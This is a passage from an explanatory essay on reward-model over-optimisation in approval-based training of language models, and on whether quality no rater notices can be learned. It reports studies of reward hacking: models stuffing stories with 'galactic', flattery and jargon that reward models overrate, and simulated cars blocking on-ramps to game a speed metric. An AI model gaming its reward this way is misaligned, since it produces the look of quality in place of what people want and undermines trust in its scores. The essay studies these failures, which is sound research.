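The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. By this formula, the gain disappears at four times the divergence where it peaks. For example, if quality peaked at the best of 100 drafts, where d is about 3.6, the gain would be gone at about five million drafts, and beyond that the winning draft would be worse than one picked at random.

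Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall if they are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, because they would only make each further gain smaller. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, even though extra length eventually stops helping. The same could happen with eyeball kicks. If the reference model's stories contain up to three striking images each, and the better ones tend to have more, a reward model may learn that more is better from data that includes no story with thirty.

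Training directly on comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits models trained this way when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length during training didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

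√(the smaller of log M and d)

where M is the number of comparisons. Setting aside constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Doubling that limit would mean raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The theory also says how far to train, which is until d is about as large as log M. Stopping sooner wastes some of the data, and going further risks over-optimisation.

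The measured peaks followed the predicted curve closely, even when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, so careless voting doesn't seem to change the basic pattern. But the experiment again used a large reward model in place of people, so it couldn't show how human opinion of the outputs changes.

### The gain from gentle training

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used ratings from people. They wanted to predict, before any training, how much human ratings would improve if a model shifted slightly towards outputs with high scores. The scores can come from a reward model, an AI judge or a single rater. For small d, they prove that

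gain ≈ A√d + B·d

A measures how closely the scores follow human ratings overall. It equals √2 · ρ · σ, where ρ is the correlation between the two and σ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. B measures how this relationship bends as the shift begins to favour high scores. B is usually negative if each extra point of score brings less human approval towards the top of the scale, though its value also depends on how lopsided the scores are. B is zero if scores and ratings follow bell curves and a straight line relates them. The best-of-n formula relies on those assumptions, so it never predicted a fall.

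Suppose people's ratings of a model's stories have a standard deviation of one point, the scores correlate with those ratings at 0.5, and B is −0.2. Then A is about 0.71.

| Divergence d | A√d | B·d | Predicted gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | −0.002 | 0.069 |
| 0.04 | 0.141 | −0.008 | 0.133 |
| 0.10 | 0.224 | −0.020 | 0.204 |

Ten times the divergence yields about three times the gain, and the bend costs more as d grows.

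With a negative B, this formula looks like the one that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. But it doesn't support predicting a peak, which in the example would come at a d of about 3.1, because it leaves out terms that matter more as d grows. Choi and colleagues treat a negative B as a sign that gains are starting to level off, not that quality will collapse.

Most of the tests stopped at a d of 0.10, and a few went up to 0.20, which is still very gentle optimisation. A model that at first wrote two stories equally often would reach 0.10 by writing one of them 72% of the time. Choosing the better of two drafts usually raises d to about 0.19.

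Within that range, the predictions were good. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. In a dataset of stories, they used one rater's scores to guide the shift and the other raters' scores to measure quality. A small shift towards the first rater's favourites (d = 0.10) raised the others' ratings by 0.33 on average, and the prediction was off by about 0.015. Including B clearly reduced the error for summaries and translations, but the reduction for stories was only 6%, which could be chance, so the stories showed no clear sign of a bend.

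These tests only gave more weight to existing outputs. When Choi and colleagues trained a small model directly on preferences, the gain, as measured by a second reward model rather than by people, was about half of what an ideal shift of the same size would have achieved.

### Fooled raters and misread raters

In the experiments with a large reward model, that model is right by definition, and over-optimisation happens because the small reward models are imperfect copies of it. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup can't capture another problem in real training, which is that raters may choose outputs that only appear to be what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

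A model could learn to write eyeball kicks because raters love them at first sight, or because a reward model overrates them when raters only mildly like them. To tell these apart, researchers need to show people and reward models the same pairs of passages, with the passages in each pair differing in one feature.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models and AI judges with those of people for five common features of AI answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to contain more of one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models did so more than half the time for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% of the time for list formatting.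 AI judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half.

The reward models' training data suggests how this can happen. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Those answers may have been better for other reasons, but a reward model can learn from even this slight preference to treat the jargon itself as a mark of quality. In the rewritten pairs, people slightly disliked the added features on average, while the reward model clearly favoured them.

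The pairs were designed to expose these biases, so 39.4% is not the models' error rate on ordinary answers. A majority vote of three people is also a noisy standard, and none of the questions asked for fiction. Still, the models, rather than the raters, made many of the mistakes in these pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs of answers that marked the exaggerated answer as worse. This reduced the models' disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

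Collecting more votes can help when a reward model predicts its raters' preferences badly, but not when the raters all fall for the same trick. In that case, the raters need more time or more experience with the patterns in the model's answers.

### Stopping early and asking again

Defenders of approval-based training can reply that over-optimisation is avoidable. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, quality rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped at the peak would still have a better model than at the start. A stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve quality at a given divergence.

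The peak in quality is hard to find because the reward model's score keeps rising past it. Somebody has to read stories from different stages of training more carefully than the original raters did. This takes far fewer judgements than training does, so a developer could afford to pay people to read slowly.

A developer can also collect new judgements as the model changes. Then the reward model learns from stories with thirty striking images once the model starts to write them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add

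b · √d · log k

to the final gain. Four rounds would therefore add twice as much as two. They assumed that each round obeys the same formula with the same constants, and didn't test this.

Collecting new judgements might also reduce the overuse of certain images, if the same people keep rating. A rater who has seen the image of a shattered jar of laughter in fifty stories may start voting against it, as Alexander's account of taste would predict. Raters newly hired for each round would not yet be tired of it.

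### Penalising each trick

A third remedy is to name each trick and penalise it as it appears. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this in a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent outputs with their scores. It looks for faults that the reward model seems to be rewarding, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every output against this list, and the training reward becomes

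reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

A penalty leaves the list once no output in a sample triggers it.

For the fiction test, Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model using prompts from LitBench and a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. When the reward model was the only training signal, the score kept climbing, but the writing became strange. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. The model's private reasoning also changed, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the Reddit forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

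With Dynalize, training produced 15 penalties for fiction, including these:

| Added at step | What the model was penalised for |
|---|---|
| 10 | dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself or goes in circles |
| 15 | garbled fragments of text |
| 40 | stakes that swell to a cosmic scale |
| 55 | characters who lecture one another on philosophy |
| 90 | repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain |
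| 95 | an opponent who is won over within a single scene |
| 135 | a twist that turns a guilty act into secret heroism |
| 175 | invented logs and official documents in the middle of the story |

GLM 5.2 also scored the stories from 0 to 100 on a creative-writing benchmark. With the reward model alone, the score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. With penalties, it peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Since the peak was also higher, the penalties seem to have done more than early stopping could.

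Baldo and colleagues tested a more permanent fix on another task, in which a model writes replies as a counsellor. They took the tricks that Dynalize had found in this task, built about 15,000 pairs in which the reply without them was better, and trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original data. Its accuracy at predicting preferences on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a model on the new reward model's scores, quality again rose and then fell. They describe the new tricks as mostly different from the old ones, although asking several questions at once appears on both lists. The new tricks were no subtler, and included offering multiple-choice answers inside a question and telling clients that their observations were "really useful".

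### Better taste or fewer tics

The fiction scores are weak evidence that the stories got better by human standards. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the results, so a model trained to avoid what GLM 5.2 penalizes should get higher scores from it. For counselling, two other AI judges confirmed the improvement, but Baldo and colleagues report no such check for fiction, and no human readers compared the stories.

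Some of the penalties, such as the one for garbled text, would improve almost any story. Others describe devices that good writers use. *Dracula* tells part of its story through a ship's log, and *The Brothers Karamazov* contains a famous philosophical lecture. The penalties are worded to catch bad uses of such devices, but the model that applies them judges one story at a time and may not distinguish bad uses from good ones. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern can be harmless in one reply and a problem only when it appears in most of them. Penalizing every story that contains the pattern is a crude correction. The penalty is at least temporary, and a story can still earn a high reward if the reward model scores it highly enough.

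If taste consists mainly of what a person rejects, as the essay in The Algorithmic Bridge argued, then a growing list of penalties is a simple kind of taste. But it is GLM 5.2's taste, not that of the people whose choices trained the reward model. On Alexander's account, avoiding cheap tricks is only half of good taste. Avoiding them leaves room for subtler patterns, but something has to reward the model for writing those, and in Dynalize that is still the original reward model. If its raters never noticed that no boat had called at the lighthouse, removing the word "galactic" won't train the model to write such details.

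Alexander also doubts that sophisticated taste deserves to win. His small daughter gets more joy from a song about a train than he remembers getting from anything. He argues that if critics banned every easy trick and then every moderately easy one, only a few connoisseurs would enjoy what was left. This is a good defence of eyeball kicks for a reader who sees one AI story a year, since the trick may still be fresh to them, but a poor one for someone who reads the model's stories every day. It doesn't justify the granite conundrum, which disappoints anyone who stops to ask what it means.

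## Whether quality that no rater recognises can be learned

New votes and penalties can remove a fault once somebody notices it, but it is less clear how they could encourage a strength that nobody notices. For example, none of the five raters can hear the cadence of the lament in Story B. Many critics think approval-based training can teach a model to write that cadence only by luck.

Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, give the best-known statement of this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that when people judge a model's actions without seeing the consequences, the model usually meets an "impenetrable ceiling", because it can't discover better strategies that its raters underappreciate. In an April 2026 WIRED interview, Silver repeated his view that human data limits language models, according to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*.

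### Equal approval, unchanged odds

The argument for impossibility has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training responds to an output only through the approval it receives.
2. Two outputs that differ only in unrecognised quality receive equal approval.
3. Training therefore can't favour the better one.

The formula for the best trained model makes this exact. If we divide the probability of one output, y, by that of another, y′, the number Z cancels:

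p(y) / p(y′) = [p_ref(y) / p_ref(y′)] · exp[(r(y) − r(y′)) / β]

When r(y) = r(y′), the last factor is 1, so the trained model keeps the reference model's probability ratio between y and y′. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues prove this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) and note that it holds for any β, so training harder doesn't help.

Suppose Story B has two versions that differ only in the cadence, and the reference model writes the plain version fifty times as often. If the raters love Story B, training may make both versions a hundred times more common, but the plain one will still be fifty times as common as the other. If they hate it, both will become rarer in the same proportion. The model's tendency to write the cadence comes from pretraining, or from fine-tuning on admired books, and approval does not change it among stories that earn the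 same score.

By the same formula, a little recognition would be enough. With β at 0.1, the version with the cadence needs a lead of only 0.1 × ln 50, or about 0.39, to become as common as the plain one. That lead corresponds to about 60% of the votes, which the version with the cadence would get if one rater in five heard the cadence and always chose it while the rest chose at random. The impossibility argument therefore applies only when hardly anyone on the panel recognises the quality.

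Real training runs don't preserve the ratio exactly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outputs, and that the penalty for leaving the reference model only opposes this push. If the penalty is too weak, the rare version of Story B may vanish even though the raters like it just as much.

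GX-Chen and colleagues propose a way to protect rare outputs. Their method sets a threshold for a good score, then gives each output above it a bonus that exactly cancels the reference model's preference for more common ones, so all the high-scoring outputs become equally likely. In the example, the version with the cadence would go from one story in 51 to one in two, even though no rater had noticed the cadence. But a rare third version, with a dull paragraph that the raters had skimmed, would get the same kind of bonus, because the method can't separate good outputs from bad ones when the raters can't tell them apart.

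### When quality competes for effort

Unrecognised quality may fare worse if a writer has to give up something the raters can see in order to achieve it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a result that the economists Holmström and Milgrom published in 1991, which says that workers neglect the parts of a job their employer doesn't measure. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of quality. It gives each kind a weight:

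measured quality: λ · (weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) · (true weight)

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) · (true weight)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the reward drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that effort on unmeasured quality never exceeds the ideal amount and usually falls short of it.

Suppose clarity and cadence each have a true weight of 1, but the reward gives clarity a weight of 1 and cadence a weight of 0. If λ is one half, the system acts as if clarity had a weight of 1 and cadence a weight of 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system puts 80% of its effort into clarity and 20% into cadence, instead of the ideal even split.

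The theorem compares the trained model with an ideal writer, not with the reference model. A reference model that put 5% of its effort into cadence would improve by moving to 20%, even if an ideal writer would put in more. Training may also make a model more skilful overall, which would give it more capacity for everything. So the theorem gives a reason to expect neglect, but it doesn't show that training makes it worse.

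It is also consistent with the equal-approval ratio. That ratio compares stories with the same score, but a story that gives up some clarity for cadence will score lower, so training will make it rarer.

### Qualities that travel together

A quality that affects no rater's judgement can still correlate with features that raters like. Suppose the raters at two companies can't hear the cadence. At the first company, raters prefer mournful stories by four votes to one, and the cadence appears mostly in mournful stories. At the second, they prefer fast-paced stories by the same margin, and the cadence appears mostly in slow ones. In each case, half of the reference model's stories have the feature that raters like, and training responds only to that feature.

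| What raters like | Cadence in stories with it | Cadence in stories without it | All stories before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mournful mood | 20% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 20% |
| Quick pace | 4% | 20% | 12% | 7% | 4% |

The first company has taught its model to write the cadence more often without knowing that the cadence exists, and the second has taught its model to write it less often. So the impossibility argument's conclusion holds only for outputs that are alike in everything else. But training can't raise the cadence's share above the 20% it already had among mournful stories, because those stories all score equally and training leaves the share within that group unchanged.

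Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee for cases like this. Suppose that a score and a quality have a correlation of ρ among the reference model's outputs, and that we measure gains in each by their standard deviations there. Then

gain in quality ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model that grows very quickly when the model starts to favour outputs that used to be rare. Let ρ be 0.5, and suppose training raises the score by half a standard deviation. The smallest χ² that allows such a rise is 0.25, and in that case quality must rise by at least 0.13 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.4, the bound falls below zero and promises nothing.

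The theorem doesn't require anyone to recognise the quality. But a developer who wants to rely on the theorem has to know ρ, the correlation between approval and the quality, and nobody can measure that correlation if nobody recognises the quality.

The correlation can also break down. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and higher average speeds normally go with shorter journeys. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to raise the average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone else sat still. Similarly, a story-writing model trained heavily for mournfulness might put a funeral on every page because that scores higher than any lament.

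### Preferences that no rater supplied

The second premise is about raters, but training usually follows a reward model, whose scores may reflect more than the raters' preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

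Across ten leading reward models and 27 positive versions of the prompt, models built on Llama tended to rank words about personal achievement higher than models built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed in 27 negative versions, such as one asking for the worst thing ever, as expected if the models value these things differently. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the underlying language models before any preference training. They then trained new reward models on identical data and found that the difference was hard to remove.

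Two answers can therefore get different scores even if the raters would have been indifferent between them. A language model trained on scholars' praise of the lament might score its cadence slightly higher, and even a small lead would be enough for training to favour it. This would be weak-to-strong generalisation that the raters' votes could never confirm. The model could just as easily inherit the opposite preference, for instance if the cadence resembled clumsy repetition. Gemma and Llama lean in opposite directions, so a developer can't assume that what a reward model adds to its raters' judgements is an improvement.

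### Raters who learn to see it

A developer could also teach the raters. They won't hear the cadence by rereading Story B, but they might after listening to a recording of the lament or reading a page by someone who grew up with it. If one rater in five then starts to hear it, training on ordinary votes can teach it to the model. The developer would need new votes, because the old ones were cast before the raters learned to hear the cadence.

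Art history has many cases of this kind of learning. Guo and colleagues note that Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art were all rejected at first because they departed from the prevailing taste, and were recognised later. Fauvism got its name in 1905, when a critic compared Matisse and his friends to wild beasts.

Training an image generator on votes from that exhibition would have made Fauvist pictures rarer, because visitors noticed the violent colours and disliked them. If nine in ten preferred a conventional portrait to a Fauvist one, training with β at 1 would cut the odds of a Fauvist picture to a ninth of what they had been, and with β at 0.5 to an eighty-first. The equal-approval ratio is milder, since it leaves a rare quality as common as it was.

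Later votes could have reversed this, but people changed their minds partly because the painters kept painting and dealers kept showing their work. A generator trained on the early votes would have produced few such pictures for people to get used to.

These cases are easy to overrate as evidence. Museums keep the rejected pictures that later generations admired, while people have forgotten the far larger number they would still reject. Rewarding whatever the public hated in 1905 would have produced mostly bad pictures. It is also hard to say whether later viewers discovered a quality the paintings had always had or the paintings changed what people liked.

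### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Research ideas offer a cleaner test because somebody can carry them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 43 ideas about language models that experts had judged on paper in an earlier study. Researchers had supplied 19 of them, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had supplied 24. Si et al. assigned each idea at random to a researcher working in that area, who spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts who didn't know where the ideas had come from reviewed the papers.

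The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but the human ideas' final lead could be chance when we treat each idea as one data point. We can therefore safely conclude that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that they were worse.

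A model trained on the first set of scores would have learned to propose more ideas like the AI agent's. Across individual ideas, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. The correlation was moderately negative for the excitement scores of the AI ideas, so choosing the AI ideas that sounded most exciting would have tended to pick those that reviewers found less exciting in the end.

The researchers may have changed the ideas as they worked, although Si and colleagues allowed changes only to experimental details, and reviewers rated both kinds of project about equally faithful to the original idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the study's reasoning step by step, stresses a simpler explanation: people reviewing an idea on paper have to guess at results that later reviewers can see.

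The experts may therefore have had adequate taste but lacked evidence. That makes this kind of unrecognised quality easier to learn than the cadence, at least in principle, because a developer can carry out the ideas and train on the later scores, though this would be expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per idea before computing costs. At that price, 10,000 comparisons, each between two new ideas, would cost over $50 million unless AI agents ran the experiments.

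### Learning from citations

Citations are an easier record to collect of what happened to an idea, because scientists already cite the papers they find useful. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to train a model called Scientific Judge. From 2.1 million papers posted online up to 2024, they built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. The model was given each pair's titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned about them, and was rewarded for picking the more cited paper.

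The table gives results for the version that did best on the main test, which has 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 70% | 83% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 72% | 83% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 77% | 89% |
| Attention online | 78% | 86% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64% | 71% |
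| Citations in mathematics, after training only on computer science | 80% | 83% |

The gains also held up in pairs of papers linked to the same senior researcher, so the judge wasn't just guessing which papers came from famous groups. But the gains probably overstate the improvement in judgement. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the same paper regardless of which was shown first, so a model could raise its score by becoming more consistent. One small model scored 5% before training, far below chance, and 62% afterwards. GPT-5.4 scored 82% on the papers up to 2024 without this training, though its training data may have included what became of them.

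Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-ups to recent papers. A panel of three AI models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time. But the figure was still 73% when the reward came from the same small model without any citation training, so citations account for only part of the improvement. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, which is a serious limitation given what Si and colleagues found.

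Scientific Judge does seem to predict verdicts that the scientific community has yet to reach. It may predict them better than individual researchers can, although the main comparisons were with other AI models. It is much harder to argue that it exceeds the community's taste, because it learned to predict the community's later behaviour. The peer-review test doesn't change this, since a review score is another form of approval.

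Citations reflect more than approval, however. People often cite a method because they tried it and it worked, so citation counts contain some information about the world that no reader of the abstract had. People also cite papers because everyone else does. A judge trained on citation counts learns from both kinds of citation, in unknown proportions.

The timing of the labels matters too. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected total future citations, but they have to train on current counts. They acknowledge that some papers attract few citations at first and become influential much later. Until that happens, training on such a paper teaches the judge to score similar work lower, much as training an image generator on the votes of 1905 would have taught it to avoid Matisse's style.

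Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use hindsight differently in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. An AI "student" scores research proposals on six criteria, such as novelty and importance, using only information available at the time. An AI "teacher" is given the later outcomes and identifies why the student's scores were wrong. For example, if the student gave high marks for novelty to proposals that merely claimed to be new, the teacher can rewrite the scoring rubric to require evidence. A separate check rejects any revision that reveals the outcome.

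This resembles how an experienced scientist learns from old mistakes, and the lessons apply to proposals whose outcomes nobody knows yet. But when Fan and colleagues asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare proposals, some had opposite preferences about the same pairs. Better evidence about how novel or general a proposal is won't settle how much weight to give novelty compared with generality.

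### Where nobody's approval sets the limit

Silver and Sutton want to replace people's advance judgements with signals from the world. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with a computer program checking each step, and later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

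A valid proof would have earned the same reward as an elegant one even if every mathematician found it ugly or baffling. If raters had scored the attempts by how promising they looked, a strange but correct line of reasoning might have scored lower than a familiar mistake. The first premise of the impossibility argument is false of this kind of training because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving, so the question of taste would return if a system chose its own problems.

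Silver and Sutton allow feedback to come from people. They contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe in advance with someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, and they count the eater's report as a signal from the world. By this standard, the researchers who reviewed the finished experiments provided a signal from the world, unlike those who scored the ideas on paper.

Fiction is harder to divide this way, because someone who has read the lighthouse story has already experienced it, and her vote reflects that experience. A developer could wait for later consequences, such as whether she still remembers the story after a year or gives it to a friend. That might reward qualities that a quick vote misses, even if she isn't aware of them. If the cadence made her remember the story without knowing why, training on whether she remembered it could teach the cadence. But if the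 cadence never affected any reader, this method would miss it too.

### Whether there is anything left to recognise

In the lighthouse example, we assumed that the cadence makes Story B better. Philosophers disagree about what "better" could mean if nobody could ever hear the cadence.

On a response-dependent view, "good" means what suitable judges would approve of under suitable conditions. Hume takes this position in his essay on taste, where he makes the joint verdict of true judges the standard of beauty. Tong and colleagues cite Hume and apply the idea to science in their definition of impact. By that definition, a sound paper that nobody will ever cite has no impact to predict. On the response-dependent view, quality beyond all possible recognition does not exist, so approval-based training loses nothing by failing to teach it.

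This doesn't solve the problem for the five raters, because one panel can miss a great deal of quality that other people would recognise. People who grew up with the lament might hear it in Story B at once. The impossibility argument still applies to the company's training data, and the remedy is to find those people or teach the raters what those people know.

On a realist view, a thing can be good whether or not anyone could appreciate it. G. E. Moore defends this view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks us to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one of mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other a single heap of filth. He thinks it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. If he is right, a story could have merits that no possible reader would detect. Training on approval alone could produce those merits only by accident, through the correlated features or inherited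 preferences that might equally lead away from them.

Silver and Sutton write as realists about strategies, since they think one strategy can be better than another even if every rater underrates it. That is easy to accept in chess, where the result of the game shows what the raters missed. A realist about fiction has to say what could show this for a story. One possible answer is the story's structure, which is a matter of fact, but readers who agree that the story contains the missing boat can still disagree about whether it improves the story.

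The response-dependent view has its own problem, the circularity that critics find in Hume. We can avoid the circle by choosing judges by how much they notice, but then we need a reason to think that their approval makes a story good.

Moore also concedes that beauty that nobody experiences has negligible value compared with people's appreciation of beauty. A company whose model writes stories for human readers could therefore agree with him about the unseen mountains and still not mind that the model never learns merits no reader could enjoy. It would have more reason to care about merits that its readers could come to enjoy but its present raters would never reward.
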